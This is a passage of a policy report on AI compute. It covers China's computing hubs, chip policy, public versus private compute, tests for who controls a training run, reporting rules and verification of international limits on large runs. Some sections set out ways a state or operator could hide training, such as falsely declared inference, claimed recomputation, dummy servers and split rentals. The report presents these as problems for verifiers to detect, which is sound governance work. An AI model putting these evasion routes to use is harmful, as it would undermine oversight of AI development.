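The patents matter because the index relies on annual reports, and a company in a hub has good reason to fill its report with the government's vocabulary whether or not it uses more data. The hub group also includes Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, where the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would probably have been strongest without any hubs. That could make the measured effect too large. On the other hand, companies elsewhere could rent computing from the hubs, which would make the measured effect too small.

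The study excluded companies that supply computing, so its results cannot show whether data centres moved. The project also aimed to help poorer western regions catch up, but the effect was stronger in the eastern hubs, in large companies and in provinces with more developed markets.

Related studies found a similar pattern. Shi and Qi (2026), in *城市算力基础设施建设、数字知识流动与数实产业技术融合*, used telecoms licences and patents from 2010 to 2023 and found that computing infrastructure did more to combine digital and industrial technology in eastern cities. *Digital economy drives regional industrial structure upgrading* evaluated China's earlier big-data zones and estimated their effects on an index of industrial upgrading at 0.23 in the east, 0.32 in the centre and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in the west. Xie, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *算力基础设施如何影响企业数字技术创新?*, examined national supercomputing centres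 and found more and better digital innovation by listed firms. This is evidence that computing centres can help companies, but it concerns a different programme.

The only evidence on construction itself is maps and totals. Irene and Nick list the ten provinces and cities with the most data-centre capacity in CAICT's 2025 figures, in order: Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Eight of the ten are in hubs, but six of those eight are in the populous east, which makes the hub count weaker evidence of success. Irene and Nick conclude that most building has gone to the outskirts of rich cities, as it does in other countries.

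Their conclusion is probably right for the stock of data centres, but it understates recent growth in Inner Mongolia, where data centres' electricity use has risen twice as fast as around Beijing. It is harder to judge how much of that growth needed a national plan. To save money, American cloud companies also build enormous sites in thinly populated areas with cheap power (Rice Business' *What really drives data center location decisions*), and Chinese companies had the same reason to go to Inner Mongolia.

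Local governments did not always keep to the eight designated hubs. Reuters found 12.4 billion yuan in state procurement for the first part of 2025, and most of it went to Xinjiang, which is outside all eight.

A proper study would measure data-centre electricity use or installed accelerators in each county, then compare the ten designated districts with undesignated places that had similar power prices, climate and distance from cities. The government has most of the data needed. Until someone does this study, it is reasonable to think that the project sped up construction in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou by an unknown amount and did not reverse the east's lead.

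### Which chips and which models

Three policies push Chinese companies towards Chinese chips. Subsidies make those chips cheaper, American export controls make the best foreign chips hard to get, and Beijing's purchase rules bar some buyers from choosing foreign ones. A rise in Chinese chips' share of purchases could come from any of these policies.

Tencent's experience suggests that chip supply mattered more than price. In 2025 it had money to spend but could not find the chips. An electricity discount or a grant for part of the hardware does not help such a buyer unless it increases chip production. In May 2026 the company said it expected the shortage to ease as Chinese chipmakers increased production, according to Business Day's *Tencent’s 9% growth misses forecast as it ramps up AI investment* (2026).

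Purchase rules make it harder to judge the effect of the other measures. The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending* (2026) reports that China recently required domestic companies to buy Chinese AI hardware, but it does not identify the rule. If the rule applied to all companies, it would go well beyond the reported guidance on state-funded centres, and the H200 purchases that Beijing approved in January would be hard to explain. The order of events in 2025 is more informative, because reports of electricity discounts came after Beijing restricted NVIDIA chips. The discounts therefore look like compensation for a switch that companies already had to make.

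Researchers could separate the effects if officials released their data. The national survey of April 2025 provides a baseline from before the restrictions and the reported discounts. A second survey would show whether the share of Chinese chips rose faster in Guizhou, which subsidises their purchase, than in provinces that are under the same national rules but offer no subsidy.

Export controls have visibly affected models. In August 2026 Tencent expected to release a larger version of Hunyuan 4 by the end of the year. By November Lau was warning that the next generation might take longer, because restrictions had reduced the advanced computing that Chinese companies could rent or build, both at home and abroad (Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026)). He said Chinese chips were good enough for inference, especially with efficient models. Tencent had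 not yet seen any harm to its cloud business, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026). There is no comparable case of a large Chinese developer changing its training plans because of a voucher or a power discount.

South Korea's competition gives the clearest example of an allocation influencing what developers build. Since Naver's exclusion, the remaining teams have had a strong reason to train every component themselves, even where a foreign one would work better.

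One way to test whether the allocations produced models that would not otherwise exist is to compare South Korean and Indian applicants that were narrowly selected with those that narrowly missed. If the teams that narrowly missed trained similar models anyway, the public chips mainly saved the winners money.

### Public and private shares of compute

Most of the largest AI supercomputers once belonged to governments, but companies now own most of them. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), compiled data on 500 systems and found that companies' share of total performance rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The most powerful public machine they identified, El Capitan at a US government laboratory, had 22% of the computing performance of xAI's Colossus. Their dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, so the trend is more reliable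 than the exact shares.

Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025 supports the same conclusion. By that count, all governments, universities and other companies together held only about 29% of the world's AI compute, and the five big American owners held the rest.

The next table compares some public or publicly supported capacity with the largest known private site. It assumes that India's accelerators are as fast as the H100 on average and that Sugon's are half as fast.

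| Machines | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,400 | 0.4% |
| South Korea's open call and reserved block | 21,000 | 1.4% |
| El Capitan, United States | 44,000 | 3% |
| India's subsidised pool, privately owned | 45,000 | 3% |
| Sugon 8000, China | 50,000 | 3% |
| Colossus 2, private | 1,500,000 | 100% |

All five public entries together come to about 11% of one company's site.

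In China the line between public and private is less clear. The state-owned carrier China Mobile reported a network of 61 EFLOPS in August 2025, about 8% of the national AI total if the two figures use the same measure. But its figure includes ordinary computing and dozens of partners' machines. Spending is easier to compare. The 24.7 billion yuan of state procurement in 2024 was about a third of Tencent's capital spending that year. Tencent's capital spending reached 81 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Procurement documents miss much of what state-owned companies invest themselves, and Tencent buys more than AI chips, but private spending is growing faster.

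### Models trained on public machines

Public machines have produced useful models, though none that led the field. In 2022, an international research project used the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer to produce BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. Its developers found that it performed about as well as the original GPT-3, then two years old, and much worse than newer English-language models. In China, Huawei and Pengcheng Laboratory trained PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend processors in 2021, an early demonstration that Chinese chips could be used to train a large language model.

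Apertus, released by Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre in 2025, is a more recent test. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its V3 model the year before on 2,048 chips, with about half as much computing, and V3 was much stronger at mathematics and programming. More public chips alone would not have closed that gap, because DeepSeek had a better design for the purpose and put more effort into training for those skills.

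But the Swiss team had other aims. It published its training data and methods, respected website owners' requests to be left out, and covered more than a thousand languages. By those standards Apertus did well. India's EKA-1 and the South Korean entries also have to be judged partly on their languages and independence, so a government should state its aim before it hands out the chips. A few thousand accelerators will probably not give a state the world's best model, but an open model in neglected languages takes much less computing power.

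### State direction or markets

The case for state direction is strongest for electricity. A power line takes years to plan and serves many users, so no single data-centre company can arrange it well. Rui Ma, founder of the research company Tech Buzz China, toured China's AI industry in 2025 and concluded that the country had solved the problem of powering data centres, while American companies were fighting over grid limits. She told Fortune (2025) that she was not an energy expert, but China's surplus of wind and solar power makes her account credible. Governments can also set common standards that no single company would pay for, and give computing time to researchers whose work has no immediate buyer.

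Defenders of planning can add that the glut of 2025 looks less foolish after the shortages of 2026, because if demand grows a thousandfold in two years, somebody has to build ahead of it. But many of the early centres had chips that the new customers did not want. An accelerator bought too soon may be obsolete before anyone uses it, although the building, substation and fibre line keep their value for decades.

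Markets have the advantage in choosing chips and locations because a company that guesses wrong loses its own money. Tencent buys for models it intends to train and can rent out whatever it does not need. Local governments in western China were counting on customers they did not have. They may also have overrated the appeal of cheap power, which ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria puts at only about 5% of a 400 MW site's total cost over three years. Skilled staff are also scarcer in the west. In 2021, 87.5% of China's data-centre specialists worked in the north, east and south.

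However, private companies build for customers who can pay, and they do not bear all the costs they impose on the grid. They also concentrate computing in a few firms, which some governments consider a risk in itself.

China's planners now describe their role in modest terms. When the NDRC gave markets the decisive role in the national network in June 2026, its spokesperson Li Chao said the commission would coordinate and give policy guidance, according to Zhang's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). *算电协同的战略升维与制度破局* (2026), by specialists at CAICT, finds mismatches between computing and electricity in location, timing and institutions. It similarly recommends both integrated planning and market mechanisms.

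Li's statement fits the evidence on utilisation better than the original building drive did, but it should not be taken too literally, since the same government restricts which chips companies may buy and directs where large data centres should be built first. The most sensible division is for the state to plan power lines, fibre and standards and pay for research access, while companies with customers decide how many accelerators to install. The NDRC reportedly demands a signed buyer before a project goes ahead, which is a step towards that division as long as the buyer is not another arm of the same local government.

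## Establishing who controls a large training run

Several organisations usually contribute to a large training run, and each can truthfully say that another is in charge. A city may own the building, a leasing company may own the chips, a telecoms carrier may assign the jobs, and a start-up elsewhere may design the model. To find out who controls the run, an investigator has to identify each organisation and ask what it could do to the run.

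### The parties to a run

| Party | What it holds | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Land and building | Evict the operator, usually after notice |
| Holder of the power account | Contract with the electricity supplier | Reduce or cut the supply |
| Chip owner | Title to the accelerators | Repossess them after a default, or decline to renew a lease |
| Operator | Administrator access to the machines | Open accounts, pause or delete jobs |
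| Tenant | The right to use some chips for a period | Submit jobs, resell time if the contract allows |
| Funder | A grant, subsidy or investment | Withhold the next payment |
| Developer | The training code, data and plan | Launch, change or abandon the run |
| Holder of the weights | A copy of the model | Run it, sell it or publish it |
| State with legal power | Laws, licences, shareholdings | Order some or all of the others to act |

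One organisation often fills several of these roles. When xAI trained Grok on Colossus, it ran the cluster, designed the model and kept the weights. Renting a cluster splits the roles between organisations, especially if the tenant resells its computing time.

### Four tests of control

An organisation controls a run to the extent that it can start the run, stop it, copy the weights, and decide how people may use the finished model. These powers often belong to different organisations.

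Starting a run takes chips, an account on the cluster, training code and data, so the developer and the operator normally have to cooperate. Stopping one is easier, since the operator can delete the job and whoever holds the power account can cut the electricity. But training software regularly saves checkpoints, which contain the weights and the other data needed to resume. A developer with a recent checkpoint can continue elsewhere if it can find the chips.

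Copying a trained model takes little time. A model with 500 billion weights takes up 1 terabyte at two bytes per weight, which a 100 Gb/s line can transfer in 80 seconds. Anyone who can read the storage for two minutes can therefore copy the result of several months' computing. After that, control of the cluster no longer matters much, because whoever has a copy can decide how to use it, within whatever limits a contract or the law can enforce.

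For each test, the investigator should distinguish what an organisation can do from what it has a right to do. An operator's engineer may be able to read a tenant's files even though the contract forbids it. A ministry may have the right to suspend a project it funds but lack access to the machines.

BLOOM, the language model trained on France's Jean Zay supercomputer, shows that the tests of control can give very different answers. The French state owned the machine, so a public body could have stopped the run. The research project then published the weights for anyone to copy, under a licence that prohibits certain uses. Owning the computer gave the state no special say over how people used the model.

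### Tracing a run step by step

The investigator should begin with the site and the chips, which are the hardest things to hide. Permits and the grid connection give the address and the maximum load, the electricity supplier knows who holds the account, and the operator has an inventory of accelerators with serial numbers. Someone should check that inventory in person. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes allegations that the group used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already gone. The paper advises inspectors to check that the equipment works and look for signs of tampering.

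Land and company registers, purchase invoices, leases and loan agreements show who could evict the operator or repossess the chips. Tracing the chips' ownership can take many steps, because NVIDIA sells some directly and others through server builders, distributors and many small resellers. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as a weak safeguard on their own, since papers can be false and companies can hide behind complicated structures. For customers who rent very large clusters, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests enhanced due diligence, a practice used in banking. It can include paying for an intelligence report on the beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately owns or controls the customer.

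Allocation records and job logs then connect the chips to a user. The allocation or rental contract, held by the funder or the operator, shows who received the chips. The operator's job log shows which account used which machines and when. From these the investigator can estimate the computing involved:

FLOP = peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers calculate this for each large customer, compare it with the accelerator-hours billed, and report the result twice a year. A customer's total is only an upper limit on the size of its largest run, because the customer could have split the same hours among many small jobs.

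If the log is not enough to settle the question, the pattern of activity may help. Heim and colleagues expect large-scale training to show steady chip use, little internet traffic and regular patterns of communication between the chips. Six cloud providers told them that they often collect such data already. Classifiers trained on more than 3,000 recorded jobs have distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. However, the researchers who produced the data mostly ran the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial cluster would have, and none of the jobs involved a customer trying to hide their activity. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

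Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud, so they can catch developers who divide their work among several providers.

The investigator then has to find out who holds the credentials and the weights. Useful evidence includes the list of people with administrator rights, the encryption keys for the checkpoints and the storage system's record of downloads. The developer holds much of this evidence, because cloud providers normally cannot inspect their customers' code and data. A digital fingerprint of the final weights file can show whether a copy found elsewhere is the same model, but no record can prove that there are no other copies.

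The investigator examines the state's powers last, after learning which organisations a government would have to direct. Some powers are contractual, such as a right to suspend the work, audit it or receive a copy of the model. Others come from shareholdings or legislation. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds on which a state can claim jurisdiction over a data centre: its location and the nationality of the company that runs it. Both China and the United States have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, so two governments can have claims on the same machine. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim becomes control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates and international agreements allow it.

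These steps can be enough for a government that has power over the parties. A foreign rival would also want evidence that there were no undeclared runs, which Baker and colleagues treat as a separate task.

### An invented run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a start-up trains a model on 10,000 H100-class chips for 116 days. A city-owned company owns the building and holds its electricity account. A leasing company owns the chips, and a state telecoms carrier leases and operates them. The start-up rents the whole cluster, and the province pays 30% of the rent. Under the start-up's contract with its parent company, the parent owns the finished weights and keeps them on its own servers.

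The meter shows an average load of 14 MW, or 39 GWh in total, which is consistent with 10,000 chips under heavy load throughout. The bills show 28 million chip-hours, enough for 10^26 FLOP at the chips' full rated speed, but they don't record how fast the chips ran, so the actual total could be much lower. The job log shows a single job running on all the machines at 40% of peak speed for 10 million seconds. The formula therefore gives 10^15 FLOP per second per chip × 0.4 × 10^7 seconds × 10^4 chips, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

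| Test | Able to do it | Has the right to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Start the run | The start-up, once the carrier opens an account | The start-up |
| Stop the run | The start-up, the carrier, the city company | The start-up at any time; the carrier if the start-up breaks the contract |
| Copy the weights | The start-up, the parent, and the carrier if the files are unencrypted | The start-up during training, the parent afterwards |
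| Decide how people use the model | The parent, and anyone else with a copy | The parent |

The carrier and the start-up have most of the control during training. Afterwards, the parent has nearly all of it, although its name does not appear in the records of the site, the chips or the rental.

The carrier's power to stop the run is also limited. If it deletes the job halfway through, on day 58, the start-up still has its latest checkpoint. It could finish on 5,000 similar chips elsewhere in another 116 days. To end the project, a government would also have to secure the checkpoints or keep the start-up from renting other chips.

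The province pays about $17 million of a $56 million rental bill and passes none of the four tests. It could change that by making the grant conditional on a right to suspend the run or to help decide how the model is released. The leasing company matters only if the carrier stops paying it.

The national government owns most of the carrier, so it can have the run stopped. Its control over how people use the model depends largely on where the parent company is registered. A parent registered in the same country has to obey that country's laws. If the parent is abroad, the government may be able to end the run and take any readable copy of the weights, but it cannot easily prevent the parent from using its own copy.

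### India, South Korea and China

| Role | India's subsidised pool | South Korea's public chips | A shared site in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | Private company | The state | A carrier, a private company or a local government's company |
| Operator | Usually the chip owner | Private cloud companies | Often a state-owned carrier |
| Developer | Start-up, university or public body | Company, university or research institute | Often a private AI company |
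| State's main power | Approving and paying for time | Taking back the chips | Directing the carrier, and legal orders |

In all three cases the developer normally keeps the weights, and a government that wants a copy or a say in their use needs a contract term or a legal power.

In India, the state at first subsidised time on private machines. It could withhold the subsidy, but only the company running the cluster could stop a job directly. The government is switching to buying five years of capacity and, according to Business Standard, will allocate the time itself as applications arrive. Officials could then end a project by giving its hours to someone else.

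India also wants its own chips for government work. The Indian Express reports that the state-run National Informatics Centre has invited bids to expand its cloud. If government staff trained a model on that cloud, the state would pass all four tests.

South Korea's government owns the chips but relies on the cloud companies Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to install and run them, so a ministry order to withdraw chips goes through a private operator. The ministry also influences when a run can begin, because companies with allocations have set up teams to agree annual supply plans and deployment schedules with the government, according to The Korea Herald. It has less control over the resulting model. Naver, for example, kept its model after the ministry dropped the company from the national competition.

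The Chinese state has several roles at a shared computing site. In Qingyang, where MiniMax and Kimi rent computing from China Mobile, local authorities handle the land and approvals. They cannot order China Mobile to delete a tenant's job, but the central government can, as the carrier's controlling shareholder. It also has legal power over the tenants through the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires companies and citizens to support intelligence work. Officials could use the law to demand a model's weights.

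China's central government could stop almost any large run in the country and could probably obtain the weights. If the developer owns its cluster, the state can't act through a telecom carrier and has to order the developer directly. The strength of these powers is mostly inferred from law and ownership, because there is no well-documented case of Beijing seizing a company's weights. It is much less clear whether the government starts many runs or decides what most models are for, since private developers choose their own designs and products.

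### Foreign tenants

A foreign tenant involves a second government and may leave fewer local records. Companies in India's subsidy scheme may now sell computing time abroad, so a foreign customer can rent their chips without applying to the IndiaAI Mission, which would then have no project file on that customer. India would still have jurisdiction over the site and the chip owner, but unless officials require reporting, only the private company's contracts would identify the customer.

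Xinhua reported in September 2026 that more overseas developers were choosing to train models in China, but it named none and gave no number. Its only supporting figures measure how often people abroad use Chinese models, which is inference, so the claim about training is poorly supported. A foreign developer training in China would give Beijing the power to stop the run and perhaps to copy the weights. The developer could still take its own copy home and decide how to use it there.

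Another Chinese developer, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, rented access to about 2,300 NVIDIA chips in Indonesia under a contract worth up to $100 million, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. If each chip matched a B200, the cluster could complete 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found the Chinese customer. On paper the operator could refuse or stop any job, but it has little reason to do so after making such a large purchase for one tenant.

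American officials treat renting computing power to Chinese customers and smuggling chips into China as separate problems. They are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, over suspicions that it diverted chips into China. Remote access was largely outside the export rules until 16 November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule that took effect immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.

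NVIDIA will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing a CNBC report. Because the limit is a percentage, it does little to prevent large runs at large sites. An operator with 10,000 H100-class chips could rent 5,000 to one Chinese developer, enough for 10^25 FLOP in 58 days.

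### Who has to report

| Rule or proposal | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | 10^25 FLOP | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | More than 10^26 operations | Took effect in January 2026 |
| US proposal on customer identification, 2024 | Cloud provider | Foreign customers | Not final when Trump took office in January 2025 |
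| US remote-access rule | Overseas data centre | Customers from listed countries | In force |
| US Remote Access Security Act | Cloud providers, if regulators require it | Remote use of controlled chips | Passed by the House, not the Senate |

The EU's AI Act puts the duty on the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. The Act calls this company the "provider", which here does not mean a cloud provider. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model's weights.

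The invented run would pass the EU threshold on day 29 but stay below California's. If the parent meant to sell the model in Europe under its own name, it would probably have to notify, even though the start-up did the training. The carrier, the leasing company and the city would have no duty under this part of the Act. The European rule therefore depends more on control over the model's use, the fourth test, than on control of the machines.

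A company that modifies someone else's model can also take on the duty. Under the Commission's guidelines, it generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the invented model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

A duty on the developer falls on the people who know what the run is for, but regulators then depend on the developer's own account. Heim and colleagues therefore want cloud providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI companies. The providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers claim and cut off those that break the rules. They consider keeping records and suspending accounts highly feasible, because providers already do both. Providers cannot currently check what data a customer trained on without looking inside the customer's files.

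In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that providers ask large customers for proof of incorporation and a general account of what the computing is for. Where relevant, providers would also investigate anyone the customer sublets to. They would check further if the use looked different from the stated purpose, for instance if a customer that had declared inference appeared to be training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and would have providers refuse computing above a threshold to anyone they had not verified.

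American law addresses only part of the problem. For nearly twenty years, cloud companies worked on the understanding that selling computing time was not an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January, would let the Commerce Department license remote access and penalise violations. The November rule already requires some identification, but the requirement depends on the customer's country rather than the size of the run, so a domestic developer could train a model a hundred times larger than the invented one without triggering it.

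The intermediary model is weakest where the developer owns the cluster, because a regulator has no separate operator's records to compare with the developer's account. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal, and a law can require it to keep the same records as an outside operator, but those records would still come from the developer. For rented clusters, it is better to have the developer report the run and the operator keep independent records, so that officials can check one against the other. Developers with their own clusters would need outside auditors.

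### Whether public ownership makes control clearer

Public ownership has real advantages. A public body usually has to document what it buys and answer to auditors. An agency that both owns and runs a cluster holds the job logs itself and can stop a job without going to court. For a research supercomputer with a single public operator, the first three steps of the investigation may take an afternoon.

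Richardson and colleagues compiled public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States up to the third quarter of 2024. Nearly all the supercomputers were public or public–private, and the cloud projects were most often public–private partnerships. The team could not identify an operator for 53% of all the projects. Some were only planned, and the figure is not broken down by type of owner, so it does not show that public projects are more opaque. But a government can evidently announce "sovereign" computing without the public learning who will run it. Among projects with an identified operator, those run by foreign companies accounted for far more investment than those run by domestic ones.

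Public ownership can also make it harder to tell who controls a run, because the state may have several roles in it. A ministry that funds a run, owns the chips and regulates the developer may be reluctant to investigate a project it has supported. The state also consists of separate bodies that make their own decisions. The invented run involves a city company, a provincial grant and a national carrier, and officials at each level could reasonably believe that another level was supervising the start-up.

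On balance, public ownership makes it clearer who can stop a run, provided one agency both owns and operates the machines. It does little to clarify who can copy the weights or decide how people use them, and those powers matter more once training ends. A private company that does everything itself is easier to hold responsible than a partnership of four public bodies. A government that divides the roles can restore much of the clarity by requiring the allocation contract to name the developer and its ultimate owner, everyone with access to the weights, and the official who may suspend the run.

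## Proving a government's account to outsiders

A government that knows who controls the large training runs on its territory may still have to convince another government that its account is true. Suppose two rival states agree to limit such runs. One declares a site with 20,000 accelerators and says that the machines answer chatbot queries 90% of the time and that it has no other large clusters. That state may own the site, employ the operator and keep the records, so a foreign verifier can't treat its documents as independent evidence.

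The verifier has to check what happened at declared sites and look for undeclared ones. For declared sites, Baker and colleagues separate three questions: whether the reported jobs ran as described, whether they followed the agreed rules, and whether any unreported jobs ran on the same machines. A state that wanted to cheat would target the check that was easiest to evade, so strict inspection of declared sites would achieve little if nobody looked for hidden ones.

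### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of verification.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the jobs they run | Attackers can probably break current versions |
| Network taps | Copies of data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Electricity use and other signals, plus re-run samples of work | Imprecise, and needs computers that both sides trust |
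| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Staff whose accounts conflict | Some people lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages, hacking | Hard for third parties to check |

In principle, each layer could cover both declared and undeclared sites, so a verifier using several would have backups. Baker and colleagues expect the layers that rely on people to be available soonest. They think a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

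Chips that kept a secure record of their own work would give the clearest view, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Replacing 4 million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each. The verifier would also have to trust whoever designed and made the chips, which an American inspector is unlikely to do in a Chinese data centre full of Huawei processors. Most other proposals therefore use separate equipment.

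### Accounting for chip-hours

A verifier can set an upper limit on a site's hidden work by calculating how much computing the site could have done and subtracting what confirmed jobs used. The operator declares how many chips each job used and for how long. Inspectors count the chips and check their identity numbers, and cameras and guarded exits prevent anyone from swapping or removing machines. The operator has to reveal its chip count and job schedule but not its code.

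The 20,000 accelerators in the example can supply 175 million chip-hours a year. Declared inference uses 90% of them, leaving 17.5 million. At the earlier H100 rate of 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, the remaining hours could supply 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the EU's threshold. If the state used every chip at once, it would reach the threshold in about 15 days. The operator would have to account for 96% of its chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP.

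At larger sites, a smaller gap in the account is enough to hide the same run.

| Accelerators | Possible FLOP in a year | Share to account for to rule out 10^25 FLOP | Share to account for to rule out 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 96% | None, as the site is too small |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 99.2% | 60% |
| 1.5 million | 1.9 × 10^28 | 99.95% | 97.4% |

An operator is unlikely to document 99.95% of its chip-hours, because chips break down and jobs crash. Chip-hour accounting therefore works much better for an agreement that limits only the largest runs, such as those on the scale of Grok 4, than for one that adopts the EU's threshold.

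The state could also declare inference that never took place. If this made up a twentieth of the declared inference, the state would gain 7.9 million chip-hours, enough for 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, even if it fully explained the other 10%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a subtler gap. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they may perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for a run that needs only 10^25. A dishonest operator could claim to have repeated calculations and use the time for something else. The verifier therefore needs evidence that the declared jobs took place and an estimate of how long they should have taken.

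### Re-running samples of declared work

The operator keeps the code, data, settings and regular checkpoints of the weights so that a verifier can check the training run. The verifier picks a few segments of the run at random. For each segment, a secure computer starts from the opening checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. To check inference, the computer gives the declared model the recorded prompts and compares its replies with the recorded ones.

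Repeating a sample of the declared inference takes little computing. A trusted cluster of 18 similar chips, running all year, could repeat a thousandth of the inference declared for the 20,000-accelerator site. Random sampling is also good at finding widespread fraud. If 5% of the records are false, 60 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, a 96% chance requires 3,200 checks, according to Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

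A match is good evidence that a recorded job produced the declared result. It cannot detect jobs that left no record, so the verifier still needs the chip-hour account. A state might also construct a false training history that passes the test, and Baker and colleagues list better detection of such forgeries as an unsolved problem. Even honest results can differ slightly, because the order of a chip's calculations affects rounding. Exact matches are possible with the same hardware, software and grouping of queries, but the operator then has to log all three.

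The files for a re-run include a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and operate the computers in the secure cluster, while the declaring state controls the room around them, blocks radio signals, checks staff as they leave and limits how much information comes out. For a simple test, the output could be a single pass or fail. Human auditors who designed new tests as they went could investigate more thoroughly, but they would learn more secrets.

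The cluster may also need the same type of chip as the site. If the declaring state's own industry makes that chip, the verifier may suspect that it has hidden functions. The developer could convert its code to run on other hardware, or the verifier could imitate the chip in software. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitation would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real chip, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

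### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Groups of chips exchange far more data when training a model together than when answering text queries. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose dividing a site into pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

Scher and Thiergart's worked example uses Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send about 131 gigabytes of updates a second. It would need only about 85 kilobytes a second to answer text queries, around 1.5 million times less. They assume that sending updates less often and compressing them would each cut this training traffic a hundredfold, together reducing it to 13 megabytes a second. A limit of 125 kilobytes a second would still make training about 100 times slower while leaving enough capacity for text.

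Link limits would make the unexplained 10% at the example site much less worrying. A pod of 128 H100-class chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, so it would need six years to reach 10^25 on its own, and the limits would make it hard for the state to combine many pods into one run.

The limits require suitable networking equipment, cameras and regular inspections, and perhaps metal enclosures to block hidden radio links. Nobody has to inspect the code, so this method protects trade secrets better than re-running. But the limits would also prevent some permitted work, such as generating video. Loading the Llama model at the restricted speed would take 75 days, so operators would need a fast connection for short periods, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise those periods to check that the pods did not exchange training updates. Scher and Thiergart present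 their numbers only as an illustration. Better methods of distributed training could make the limits ineffective.

### Recording traffic at the boundary

In June 2026 Cankaya and colleagues proposed a gateway device that would record what enters and leaves a data centre. They designed it mainly for sites that serve chatbots. It would sit inside the building, after the point where the site decrypts incoming data.

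1. The device overwrites parts of each data packet, such as port numbers, that someone could use to carry a hidden message. Where the new values must be random, both sides generate them jointly so that neither can choose them.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
3. It computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes and that nobody can convert back into the original.
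4. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the full data.
5. The verifier later selects hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

Each side can use its own processors in the device, because optical splitters give each a copy of what the other's equipment sends. This helps rivals such as the United States and China, who would struggle to agree on a chip that both trusted. A verifier could guess very short messages by hashing likely words until one matched, so the operator should combine at least ten tokens, or many packets, in each hash.

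On pessimistic assumptions, a site with 100,000 GPUs would generate 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. The hard drives to store it would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Companies already sell many of the parts, but nobody has tested the complete system.

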